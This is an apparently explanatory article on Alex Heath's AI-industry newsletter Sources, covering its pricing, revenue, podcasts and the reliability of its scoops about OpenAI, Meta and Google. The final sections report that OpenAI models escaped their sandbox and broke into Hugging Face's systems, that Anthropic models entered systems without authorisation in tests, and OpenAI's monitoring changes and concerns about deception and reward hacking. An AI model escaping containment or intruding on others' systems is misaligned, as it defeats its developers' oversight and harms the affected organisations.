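# Sources: Alex Heath's newsletter on AI companies

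## How Sources began, and how it is published and paid for

Sources is an email newsletter about the companies competing to build artificial intelligence. Alex Heath, a technology reporter, owns and writes it, and publishes it on Substack, where writers charge readers directly. He launched it in September 2025, when he left his job as deputy editor of the technology site The Verge. In its first year, it mostly published scoops and interviews with the heads of AI companies. In September 2026, Heath became a partner at Sound Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. He still runs the newsletter, along with an interview podcast of the same name.

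### From Command Line to Sources

By then Heath had covered technology for more than a decade, at Business Insider, at The Information (a subscription site for technology business news) and, from 2021, at The Verge. For most of that time AI was not his subject. In *I deeply regret not paying more attention to AI as a field* (2026), he told the investor Hunter Walk that he had spent about ten years trying to be the best social media reporter in the world. He said that for a while he knew Facebook's organisation chart better than many of the employees he spoke to. His best-known scoop from those years was that Facebook would rename itself Meta. He now wishes he had taken AI seriously before ChatGPT came out.

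Sources grew out of Command Line, a paid newsletter that The Verge started in January 2023 with Heath as its writer. Subscribers paid $7 a month or $70 a year for an issue every Thursday, according to Ahmed (2023), in *The Verge debuts new tech newsletter led by Heath*, and non-subscribers got occasional previews. Heath has since called it The Verge's first paid newsletter, but The Verge announced it as its second paid product, after Hot Pod, a newsletter on the podcast industry that it had bought the year before. Heath spent more than two years selling inside news to subscribers under The Verge's name before he started Sources on his own.

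In an interview excerpted in *Tech journalist Heath on striking out on his own* (Roush, 2025), Heath said he left because friends had gone independent and none regretted it, and because AI was moving too fast for him to put it off. He told Walk that he did not think the subject was necessarily best covered alone, but that it was freeing to cover it in his own style. He named Casey Newton, Emily Sundberg and Matt Belloni as models. Newton had long pushed him to make the move. Heath wanted to become half as relevant to the technology industry as Belloni is to Hollywood.

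Heath launched Sources on 16 September 2025 with a post saying that he had taken no outside funding and would publish at least two issues a week. Free subscribers would receive one of them. Paying subscribers would receive every issue, have access to the comments and be able to message Heath directly. The first paid issue went out the next day with a preview of his interview with Mark Zuckerberg. The full interview ran the day after that as the first episode of ACCESS, a podcast Heath was starting with Ellis Hamburger.

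Sources was independent in that Heath owned it and bore the risk, but Vox Media, which then owned The Verge, stayed closely involved. It distributed ACCESS through its podcast network. Axios (2025) reported on launch day that The Verge would republish one issue of Sources a week and keep Heath on its masthead as a contributing writer, and that Vox Media would help sell the newsletter's advertising. Few reporters who leave a newsroom for Substack start with either a large publisher's sales staff or a weekly slot in front of their old readers.

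### How a Substack subscription works

Setting up a publication on Substack is free. Readers join the free list by entering an email address, and the paid list by also entering a card number. For each issue, the writer decides how much each list can see by using a paywall, which limits all or part of the issue to paying subscribers. If the paywall is partway down an issue, free readers get a preview and an invitation to pay. From January 2026, Heath also delayed the paywall on two issues a week, leaving them open to everyone for up to seven days.

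Substack makes its money by taking 10% of paid subscription revenue, and writers keep the other 90% minus card fees, according to Substack's *Make money doing the work you believe in*. Press Gazette reported the same 10% cut in 2026. Stripe, the payment processor, charges 2.9% plus 30 cents per payment and a further 0.7% for recurring billing, according to Crystal's *Substack for Course Creators*, which took the rates from Substack's fee page in August 2026. (Crystal writes for Ruzuku, a company that sells a rival kind of platform, but these are standard rates.) On a $99 annual subscription, Substack takes $9.90 and Stripe about $3.86, leaving the writer about $85. A $10 monthly subscription loses a larger share to fees, 16.6% against 13.9%, because the 30-cent fee is charged every month. Apple takes another 15% to 30% when a reader subscribes inside the iPhone app, though Substack's default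 setting raises the in-app price to cover that.

In return, Substack handles hosting and payments and recommends publications to one another's readers. Substack says in *Now is the time to start a media business* that more than 30% of new paid subscriptions come from within its own network. It also runs a support programme that can cover legal fees and legal review before publication, which matters to a reporter who prints leaked documents and no longer has an employer's lawyers. Publishers on Substack own their content and subscriber lists, so Heath could take both to another platform. The copyright line on the Sources podcast website names a company, Heath Media LLC. Heath wrote in September 2026 that he would continue to own and run Sources separately from his work at Sound Ventures.

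### Prices and pace

Heath changed the terms after less than four months. In the issue of 5 January 2026, Sources (2026), he announced "Sources 2.0", which would come out four times a week, from Monday to Thursday, instead of two or three. Each issue would have an introduction, a lead story, a few shorter items, a section that changed with the day, and links. The price went up to $99 a year or $10 a month, but people who already paid would keep their original rate unless they cancelled and came back. Heath did not restate that rate, so the launch price is unclear, except that it was lower. Most early subscribers were on annual plans, he noted, which means that much of the first year's subscription income came in at the lower price.

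By the middle of 2026 the monthly price had gone up again. *Sources*, the newsletter's entry in Sidestack's directory of Substack publications, lists $15 a month and still $99 a year. Paying monthly for a full year therefore costs $81 more than an annual subscription, up from $21 under the January prices. Such a gap is a common way to steer readers towards annual subscriptions, which also save Heath some of the payment processor's flat fees. His current About page lists no price, so the Sidestack figures are the best guide to what a new subscriber pays.

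Heath now promises fewer issues. In spring 2026 he offered three to four a week, according to his text preserved in Newsletterly's directory entry for *Sources*. On the current About page he offers two to three, and free subscribers get "occasional issues" instead of the weekly one they had at launch. Someone who subscribed in January for four issues a week would renew at the same $99 for perhaps two or three.

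Heath's actual output is somewhat harder to determine. Reletter's *Sources*, another directory entry, listed 157 issues in late November 2026, or about two and a half a week since launch. That total may include podcast episodes, which Heath posts on the same site. Recent issues were less frequent and different in kind. Only four had appeared in the previous 25 days, and three were interviews or profiles of executives and investors. In the fourth, Heath remarked that it had been a while since he had written an "old-school, non-podcast newsletter".

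### Where the money comes from

In September 2026 Heath told Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups and venture capital, that Sources had brought in more than $1 million since its launch a year earlier, largely from companies that pay to place messages in the newsletter or podcast. The first sponsor was Brex, which sells company cards and expense software. Heath announced that deal as a "brand partnership". Constellation, an electricity producer, sponsored the issue in which he announced his new job.

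The $1 million is Heath's own figure, and he has not published a breakdown, but it puts a rough limit on the number of paying readers. If the total was exactly $1 million and "largely" means more than half, subscriptions brought in less than $500,000. At $99 each, that is at most about 5,050 people on full-price annual plans.

Several of the assumptions behind that number are shaky:

- The total was "more than" $1 million. At $1.2 million the same sum gives about 6,060.
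- Early subscribers paid less than $99, so the same money could stand for more of them. If everyone had paid $70, the old price of Command Line, the ceiling would be about 7,140.
- Readers who pay monthly and stay all year pay $120 or more, which pulls the ceiling down.
- The total may include money from podcasts as well as from the newsletter, and that would pull it down further.

The true number is probably far below any of these ceilings. Sidestack labels Sources "100+ paid subscribers", and labels other publications on the same page "1000+" or "10K+". If those are steps on a scale, Sources had fewer than a thousand paying readers when Sidestack recorded it. A thousand readers paying $99 each would bring in $99,000. Even at $15 a month for a full year, they would bring in $180,000, less than a fifth of Heath's total. The label is weak evidence and may well have been out of date, but it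 is consistent with Heath's account of where the money comes from, and it suggests that "largely" may be an understatement.

This mix is unusual for a newsletter of this kind. Poynter (2026) reported owners' figures for two successful independent publications, both of which get most of their income from readers. Tangle, a politics newsletter with twelve full-time staff, takes in about $4 million a year from subscribers and about half a million from advertising. Marisa Kabas's The Handbasket has around 4,100 paying readers at $80 a year or $8 a month, and grosses in the low to middle $300,000s a year. Most people who try this earn much less. Poynter cites a survey of 43 independent journalists, working chiefly in video, in which 56% could not support themselves from the work. Heath passed $1 million in a year, apparently with fewer paying readers than Kabas has.

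He could do so because of who his readers are. Heath's About page describes them as "thousands of decision-makers" at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Sequoia and Goldman Sachs. A company that wants to reach such people will pay a good deal for a small list, and it has no reason to care whether they read on the free tier or the paid one. Heath's stated reason for keeping some issues free in January was that he wanted the newsletter to be valuable to the majority who do not pay, but the choice also makes commercial sense. Substack takes its 10% from subscriptions, so it gets no share of what sponsors pay Heath directly.

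By Heath's own figures, readers supply the smaller part of Sources' income. Most of it depends on his keeping the attention of people inside the industry he writes about. The launch post gives a different impression. In it, Heath asked for subscriptions under the line "reader-supported publication" and wrote that a sustainable business was impossible "without making something worth paying for".

### The podcasts, and the end of the Vox Media arrangement

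ACCESS was looser than the newsletter. Heath and Hamburger, a former Verge reporter who had since worked for start-ups and Snap, discussed the week's news and then interviewed a guest, usually the founder or chief executive of a technology company. Heath described their model to Walk as "Smartless for tech", after the celebrity talk podcast, and said he could be less of a reporter on ACCESS. The show came out weekly, and episodes usually ran for a little over an hour. Play Podcasts' *ACCESS* lists 34 episodes, the last dated 14 May 2026, when the show was still active.

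Six days later Vox Media announced that it had agreed to sell its podcast network, along with *New York* magazine and the news site Vox, to James Murdoch's investment firm, according to Axios' *Vox Media sells podcast biz, some publishing brands to James Murdoch's Lupa* (2026). The next record of a Heath podcast is Sources' *Trailer*, in which he announced the "launch episode" of the Sources podcast, an interview with Sam Altman of OpenAI, for 1 September 2026. The Sources podcast therefore replaced ACCESS at some point between mid-May and the end of August. Only the timing suggests that the sale caused the change. Heath did not mention ACCESS when he introduced the new show in the Sources post *Joining Sound Ventures*.

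The change gave Heath a show under his own brand, with his company's name on the website and no co-host billed. He has also added the ACCESS back catalogue to it. For example, *Substack's CEO on AI slop, free speech, and taking on YouTube*, an ACCESS episode that he and Hamburger recorded at a launch party in Notion's San Francisco office, is now on the newsletter's site under the title "Sources with Alex Heath". A count of Sources podcast episodes may therefore include episodes originally made for ACCESS.

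In June 2026 Vox Media sold The Verge to Penske, the publisher of *Variety* and *Rolling Stone*, according to Mediagazer's summary of a *Hollywood Reporter* story. The deals to sell the site that republished Sources and the podcast network that carried ACCESS thus came within about a month of each other, with different buyers. It is unclear whether The Verge still runs a weekly issue of Sources. Heath's About page mentions the site only as one of the places where he used to work, and it gives his own email address for advertisers.

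### From reporting to analysis

Heath has rewritten his description of Sources several times, shifting the emphasis toward original reporting. At launch he described it as a newsletter about "the tech industry's inside conversation". In January 2026 the footer advertised "scoops, unique analysis, and interviews", and the description that Walk quoted that month began with "original reporting and unique access". The spring version listed "original reporting, analysis, and interviews", and below it Heath invited people with sensitive tips to contact him on Signal, the encrypted messaging app.

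By June 2026, Heath was describing the newsletter as "original analysis and exclusive interviews", with no mention of reporting. The current About page does not invite readers to send tips. He announced that he was becoming an investor about three months after June, so the new job alone cannot explain the change in description. Talks about the job might, since by September he had known Guy Oseary, the founder of Sound Ventures, for about a year, and they had first discussed an advisory role. Heath may also have been describing how he now spent his time. The footer of the September post is vaguer. It mentions neither reporting nor analysis and describes Sources only as a newsletter about "the AI race and the people shaping it".

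He did not make the change everywhere. In late November, more than two months after he told Newcomer that he was "hanging up my capital J journalist hat", Reletter's listing still had the tagline "Reporting on the AI race".

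## How Sources gets and reports inside news

Heath told Walk that an informant's motives are usually easy to work out. He said people pass on information they shouldn't because they feel slighted, want to force a change, or like to gossip. He added that the people whose information leaks often underestimate gossip as a motive. That is plausible, since a company looking for a leaker will naturally start with whoever has a grievance.

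Heath said a source's motive does not much affect how far he trusts the information, as long as it consists of facts he can verify, such as internal documents or chat logs. He still tries to corroborate it, and few things bother him more than getting something wrong. With a new source, he starts by assuming the worst intentions.

This is partly right, because a memo's authenticity doesn't depend on who sends it. But the informant also chooses which memo to send, and someone who wants to force a change is unlikely to send one that weakens their case. Heath did not tell Walk how many people he needs to hear something from before he publishes it, or whether he always asks the company first. His account also covers only leaks, although several of his stories about OpenAI and Meta came from a spokesperson or an executive speaking on the record.

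### Ads in ChatGPT

On 24 September 2025, eight days after Sources launched, Heath reported in *OpenAI is looking for an ads chief* (2025) that Fidji Simo was looking for someone to bring advertising to ChatGPT. Simo had started the month before as OpenAI's CEO of Applications, in charge of most of the company outside research, infrastructure, consumer hardware and safety. She had been meeting candidates, including former colleagues from Facebook. The new executive would oversee all of OpenAI's revenue, including subscriptions, and Heath expected the person to report to Simo.

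He attributed this to "sources". In the free part of the issue, he does not say how many there were, hint at where they worked or mention a document. He may have got the story through his old Facebook beat, since Simo was interviewing some former Facebook employees.

OpenAI had already said that it was exploring ads in ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Searching for Ad Chief to Bolster Monetization*. PYMNTS asked the company about Heath's story but had received no reply when it published. On the same day, Ad Week reported on an OpenAI job listing for an engineer to build tools for managing ad campaigns. The listing concerned OpenAI's "paid marketing", so it may have had more to do with buying ads for ChatGPT than with selling ads inside it. Heath's story added that a senior executive was already interviewing people to run the ad business, which is much stronger evidence that OpenAI intended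 to sell ads than its statement that it was exploring them.

The next piece came on 5 January 2026, the day Simo published a product roadmap. Sources reported that the version for employees mentioned a plan to start testing ads, which the public version left out. Heath again relied on informants and did not quote the internal text. He credited The Information, which had learned from OpenAI over the holidays that it planned to detect "commercial intent" in a conversation and show relevant ads. OpenAI had therefore more or less confirmed the plan before Heath's piece appeared. He added that tests were the next step.

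OpenAI announced the ads eleven days later, on 16 January. Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that they would appear at the bottom of answers "in the coming weeks" for American users of the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan. The first ones appeared on 9 February. The announcement came 114 days after Heath's original scoop, and the first ads came 138 days after it.

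The announcement confirmed the ads but not the job search. Sources' closest follow-up on the search is in a later issue, *OpenAI takes aim at Anthropic's coding mojo*, which says OpenAI was building its ads team under Vijaye Raji and Asad Awan, both formerly of Facebook. It is unclear whether either got the job Heath had described, which covered subscriptions as well as ads. He had written that talks were ongoing, so a change in the role would not make the original story wrong.

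### The 250-gigawatt note

The September issue had a second scoop, an internal note from Altman to employees about Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Altman's goal was 250 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2033, roughly the output of 250 large nuclear reactors. That is about a third of peak power consumption in the United States, according to The Information's *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?*, and 25 times the capacity that OpenAI and Nvidia had just agreed to develop together.

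Other outlets soon treated the figure as established, or nearly so. The Information wrote that Altman had floated it inside OpenAI. The Bloomberg opinion column *Altman's AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible* (Denning, 2025) kept the word "reportedly". Several outlets may have repeated a single leak, since Denning was clearly relying on other people's reporting and the free part of The Information's piece does not explain its sourcing.

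Altman had nearly made this ambition public already. A day earlier he had written on his blog that he wanted a factory able to produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, as PYMNTS noted. At that rate 250 gigawatts would take a little under five years. The internal note added a total and a deadline, so the goal could be compared with OpenAI's existing capacity. OpenAI put its 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in an investor memo described by Quartz (2026). To reach 250 by 2033 it would have to grow about 130-fold, doubling roughly every 14 months for eight years. According to The Information, this is unlikely without a breakthrough in nuclear fusion or AI servers in space. The scoop was only that Altman had told his staff he wanted this capacity, so it is accurate whether or not he gets it.

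### The adult-mode delay

In October 2025 Altman announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow erotic conversations. On 6 March 2026 Heath reported in *Liz Reid on where Google Search ends and Gemini begins* (2026) that OpenAI had postponed it. The subtitle mentions the pause, but the story is paywalled, so non-subscribers know it mainly through outlets such as Engadget. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* credited Heath with reporting the delay first and repeated what an OpenAI spokesperson had told him. The spokesperson said the company was delaying the launch to concentrate on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality. OpenAI still wanted to release adult mode, the spokesperson said, but that would "take more time".

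OpenAI's confirmation gave Heath strong evidence of the delay, but he had only the company's word for the reason. On 25 March, less than three weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. Staff, advisers and investors had objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI now said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Both explanations could be true, and the opposition may have strengthened after 6 March, but anyone who took the first statement at face value would have expected the feature to launch late.

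### One memo, two outlets

On 24 March 2026 Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams. Heath (2026) spent part of that day at OpenAI's headquarters and wrote about the change that day in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*. Safety would move into the research organisation under Mark Chen, and security into the scaling organisation under Greg Brockman. Altman would concentrate on fundraising and data centres. Simo became CEO of "AGI Deployment" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). OpenAI had also finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. Pretraining is the first phase of development, in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data.

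The Information reported the same message under the label "Exclusive". Its free preview includes the Spud news and Altman's reasons but, unlike Heath's, does not name the executives who took over the two teams.

Reporters usually credit a story to whoever published it first, even if they have their own copy of the document. When Simo went on medical leave in April, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) credited The Information with the original report, although Axios had reviewed the internal memo itself. It is unclear whether Heath or The Information reported the Altman memo first, because neither preview shows the hour of publication. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* credited The Information for Altman's remarks about Spud, some of which Heath had also quoted. Heath did not call his version exclusive,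 but only his public preview showed which executive got which team.

The overlap is more useful to readers than a true exclusive because two reporting operations, apparently with separate informants, described the same reorganisation. Reuters reporting republished in iTnews' *OpenAI Drops AI Video Tool Sora* (2026) then confirmed Simo's new title and the change in Altman's responsibilities. OpenAI later went further in the same direction. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, under the new title of VP of Research and Safety, and the head of safety systems left.

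Reuters also gave fuller attribution in its report. It numbered its sources, of whom there were at least four, and said which of them made particular claims. Heath wrote that OpenAI closed Sora, its video app, because the app used so many chips, but he gave no basis for this in the free text. Reuters' fourth source said much the same, so Heath was probably right. He was less precise about Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI, which he called a "handshake" agreement. Reuters reported that the companies had publicly announced a three-year deal, though it never closed and no money changed hands.

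### Meta

Heath told Walk that, as far as he could tell, he had more scoops on Meta and the other main social media companies than anyone else. At Sources he has used unnamed informants to report on Meta too, notably for a story about Peter Steinberger. Steinberger created OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own and became popular very quickly in early 2026. Meta and OpenAI both wanted to hire him, and in mid-February Altman announced that Steinberger was joining OpenAI. A few days later, Heath (2026) reported in *How did Meta lose the ClawFather?* that Meta had offered more money but that Steinberger preferred OpenAI's "vibe and vision".

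Most of the rest of the free text comes from Steinberger's podcast interview with Lex Fridman, including the detail that Mark Zuckerberg had contacted him on WhatsApp. Meta's interest was also already known. OODA Loop's *OpenAI in Advanced Talks to Hire OpenClaw Founder, Team* described Meta as "aggressively courting" him before he chose, and Engadget's *OpenAI has hired the developer behind AI agent OpenClaw* repeated a report that both offers were in the "billions". Heath's new claim was that Meta's offer was higher. That fits Steinberger's comment to Fridman that he doesn't do this for the money. But Heath gave no figures in the free text, and the claim flatters OpenAI, so anyone there would have had a reason to spread it.

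Other outlets got important documents about Meta's AI labs. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) drew on a memo by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, to report that the company was cutting about 600 jobs in its superintelligence lab. The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* says The Information had an internal memo on the progress of Avocado, the model Wang's team was building. Heath interviewed Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Bosworth told him that the first model under Wang had become available inside Meta that month and that the initial feedback was "tremendous".

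Bosworth also told a press briefing in Davos that the lab had delivered its first models internally and that they were "very good", as Reuters reported in *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month*, so Heath's version was not much of an exclusive. Meta released Avocado as Muse Spark on 8 April, a week after the end of the quarter given in earlier reports. Meta told Axios at the time, in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), that the model significantly narrowed the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, a more modest claim than "tremendous".

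An earlier story, *Humanoid robots are Meta's next 'AR-size bet'* (Heath, 2025), also relied on Bosworth, who compared the company's robotics effort to its bet on augmented reality and said he had started it at Zuckerberg's direction. Heath acknowledged that others had already reported the team's existence. The new information was Bosworth's explanation of his strategy as the person in charge. Heath reasonably inferred from the comparison that Meta would spend billions, but that figure did not come from Bosworth.

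### Court files

On the day OpenAI announced its ad tests, Heath published a story based on public evidence from a lawsuit rather than on informants. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that its leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. Thousands of pages of evidence became public in January 2026, and *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) presents what Heath thought mattered. The files included partial depositions (sworn pretrial testimony) from Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and two of the board members involved in firing Altman in 2023.

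The files were public, and other reporters read them too. Briefly's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails* summarised another outlet's nine revelations from more than 100 documents. By the time Heath published, it was already known that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had held $4 billion in vested shares when Altman was briefly fired. Heath's contribution was to select highlights, drawing on his own reporting on the firing. His highlights are behind a paywall, but the files are free, so a sceptical reader can check what he left out, which is impossible with a leaked memo when only a few sentences are public.

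The case also shows the limits of Heath's preference for documents. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no document or text message had provided conclusive evidence. The judge said the trial depended on whom the jurors believed.

### Errors, denials and the paywall

Neither PYMNTS nor Engadget quoted a denial when they picked up Heath's scoops about OpenAI, which is mildly reassuring, although a company's silence doesn't confirm a story. The most obvious errors in Sources are small. The issue that named the heads of the ads team misspells the names of Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, and the company ElevenLabs.

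Larger errors would be harder for outsiders to find, because the free text often stops just before the inside news. It ends before the Altman note in the September 2025 issue and before the adult-mode story in the March 2026 issue. In an issue from the CES trade show, Heath (2026) asked about reports that Meta had paused the international rollout of its new display glasses, and the free text ends with that question.

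Non-subscribers can check whether something later happened, but often not how firmly Heath predicted it, whether he had a document or only someone's word, or which other outlets he credited. Second-hand accounts can lose such details. For example, Heath wrote that the ads chief "is expected to" report to Simo, while PYMNTS's summary said the successful applicant "would". The paywall on that issue came with seven days' free access to the full archive, which is enough time to check many old scoops.

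## What the interviews with AI executives added

Most of Heath's scoops came from people he did not name. His interviews are with named executives, usually on tape, and anyone can quote their words back to them later. The interviews remove the doubt about whether a leak's informant really knows, but they add another because executives decide what to disclose and when, and usually have something to launch or defend.

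Critics call this access journalism, meaning reporting that depends on powerful people continuing to talk to the reporter. The argument for it is that it puts executives' statements on record, where they can later count against the speaker if they are specific enough to turn out false. Such records can last. Marquette University, for example, keeps a transcript of Heath's September 2025 interview with Zuckerberg, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025).

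The case against these interviews is that a reporter who needs the next one has a reason to go easy in this one, and readers can't tell which questions he dropped. Heath is more exposed to this pressure than most reporters, because Zuckerberg was his first guest on ACCESS, and Altman and Zuckerberg were his first two on the Sources podcast.

### Simo on ads and the Code Red

Heath and Hamburger interviewed Fidji Simo at her home in Los Angeles on 6 February 2026, three days before the first ads appeared in ChatGPT, and released the conversation on 11 February. In *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red* (2026), Heath called it her first extended interview since she joined OpenAI. He had already reported that OpenAI was looking for an ads chief. In the interview, Simo, the executive in charge, explained how the ads would work.

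Simo said ads in ChatGPT would be more like Google's, which respond to what a person is looking for, than like the Facebook system she had helped build. OpenAI's plan to detect "commercial intent" was already known, so this was not entirely new. She also said the model would have no information about an ad on the screen unless the user asked about it. It would then give a neutral assessment, even if that meant telling the user that one of the advertisers was "not really good". She accepted that some brands would hate this. The claim about neutral assessments is the most useful in the interview because anyone who sees an ad in ChatGPT can test it by asking about the ad.

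Simo's forecast that ads would remain a minority of revenue for "probably forever" is harder to use. Heath called it "a claim worth stress-testing", since OpenAI was considering a stock market listing. A minority of revenue could also be a lot of money. By August OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $40 billion, according to *Time* figures repeated in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), so ads could have brought in $19 billion a year and still fit the forecast. Simo is also no longer at OpenAI to answer for it, having left by late August according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Verge.

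The Code Red was an internal push to improve ChatGPT and speed up its growth. OpenAI had declared it in December 2025, under pressure from Google and Anthropic. Simo said that it affected only the ChatGPT and product research teams, from which outsiders could learn something about how OpenAI divides its research. She also said that OpenAI hoped to end it by releasing a new model "soon", but she gave no date she could be held to.

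### Hassabis in Davos

On 20 January 2026, four days after OpenAI announced its ad tests, Heath interviewed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, before a live audience in Davos. Heath published part of the conversation the same day in *Google's AI boss* (2026). Hassabis said Google did not have "any plans" to put ads in its chatbot, Gemini. He found it interesting that OpenAI had turned to ads this early, and added, "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue."

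Google's position was already public. 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind CEO reiterates 'no plans' for Gemini ads* noted that Google's head of global ads had said much the same in December. Hassabis also gave Axios a very similar answer to the one he gave Heath, in *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), which was published the next day and labelled "Exclusive". The news in Heath's version was the remark about revenue. Heath wrote that the exchange had gone viral in *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind*, where he published the full interview and thanked a company called Disruptive for making it possible.

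Hassabis's remark about having no plans spread because it was a jab at a competitor. It commits him to little, because a company with no plans now can make some later without having lied.

In *AI Lab Leaders Exchange Criticism at Davos World Economic Forum*, Heath wrote that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had spent the week "taking shots at each other like candidates in a presidential primary". One of those shots was the jab made in answer to his own question. The quarrel over ads continued after Davos, and when he interviewed Simo 17 days later, the topics included Anthropic's "attack ads".

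### OpenAI's August 2026 pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, the closed environment used to test them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that Astra, its next family of models, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" threshold in its safety policy.

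Heath's article on the slowdown, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), ran in *Time*, not in Sources, on the day OpenAI announced the slowdown. Altman told him the decision came from a collection of research observations showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*. (Misalignment means that a model acts against the goals its developers intended.) Altman had said this the week before, so Heath knew about the slowdown before the announcement. That he published the same day suggests that the two sides had agreed on the timing.

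OpenAI's own post was more informative on most points. For example, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

But OpenAI was vaguer about misalignment than its chief executive. It wrote that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, and that "signals" from upcoming models called for a broader approach. It said that deception and reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing the task) "will create increasingly serious risk", but did not say that its researchers had seen them in unreleased models. Someone who read only the post would conclude that OpenAI had paused because of a break-in and a model that was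 very good at hacking. The most important thing Heath's interviews added was Altman's statement that its models' behaviour was also a reason.

Still, "various degrees" could cover anything from cheating on a coding test to resisting human oversight. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave Altman some reason not to make the admission and makes it more believable. But he also stood to gain, because OpenAI looked more cautious than Anthropic. Four days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

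Much of the rest was already public or went to other reporters too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had said by the end of July that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI also briefed reporters generally on 18 August, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns. In that briefing, OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This gives Altman's account some support, since it means OpenAI had other reasons to act.

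Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of safety research: "We are very far from everything running back to normal." Her statement is blunter than OpenAI's post, but the company had already written in the post that many Astra workloads remained paused. OpenAI has since held back one version of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

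### Why Anthropic had not paused

Three days later, Heath covered the story in the Sources article *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026). He suggested three reasons why Anthropic might not have paused. Its alignment work could be ahead of OpenAI's. Its internal models could be less capable, and so not yet show the same problems. Or it could be seeing warning signs it had not discussed. In the free part of the article, he did not choose between these reasons or quote anyone from Anthropic.

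Anthropic's own answer, as Axios reported it, was closest to the first. The company said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. There is some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic's models had also got into systems without authorisation during tests, although they had not broken out of a sandbox and Anthropic had given them internet access by mistake.

Another possibility is that OpenAI paused to catch up on safeguards. It used the two weeks to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools. A company that had done this work earlier would have had less need to stop, regardless of how its models behaved. Heath did not raise this possibility in the free part of the newsletter.

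Heath was more interested in the money. He correctly noted that the 20% applied only to the monitored activity, not to all of OpenAI's internal use, but still called it "a substantial compute tax" and thought investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a listed company. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment. Both companies were preparing to list, and Sound Ventures, which Heath joined the following month, had stakes in both.

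### The Time cover story and the Altman podcast

The *Time* cover story, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), came out on 26 August. Heath spent two weeks at OpenAI's headquarters and talked with Altman for more than two hours, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026). He also interviewed more than 20 executives, employees, investors, customers and competitors. These interviews partly answer the objection about goodwill, since customers and competitors have no reason to protect Altman.

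The cover story also included an embarrassing explanation that OpenAI had left out of its own account of the break-in. In its post, OpenAI had written only that its monitoring did not cover all runs that used tools. According to 爱范儿's summary of the cover story, OpenAI admitted to Heath that it already had a warning tool that monitored models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on because it underestimated what the models could do.

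Other parts of the piece are weaker evidence. Altman conceded that "We clearly had some missteps as a company" (quoted in ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*, 2026) and said OpenAI was behind where it wanted to be in products and pretraining. This was hard to deny by then, because Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion. OpenAI also put itself 80% of the way to artificial general intelligence, according to the summary above a Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026). Nobody can show that figure to be wrong, because there is no agreed measure of the whole distance.

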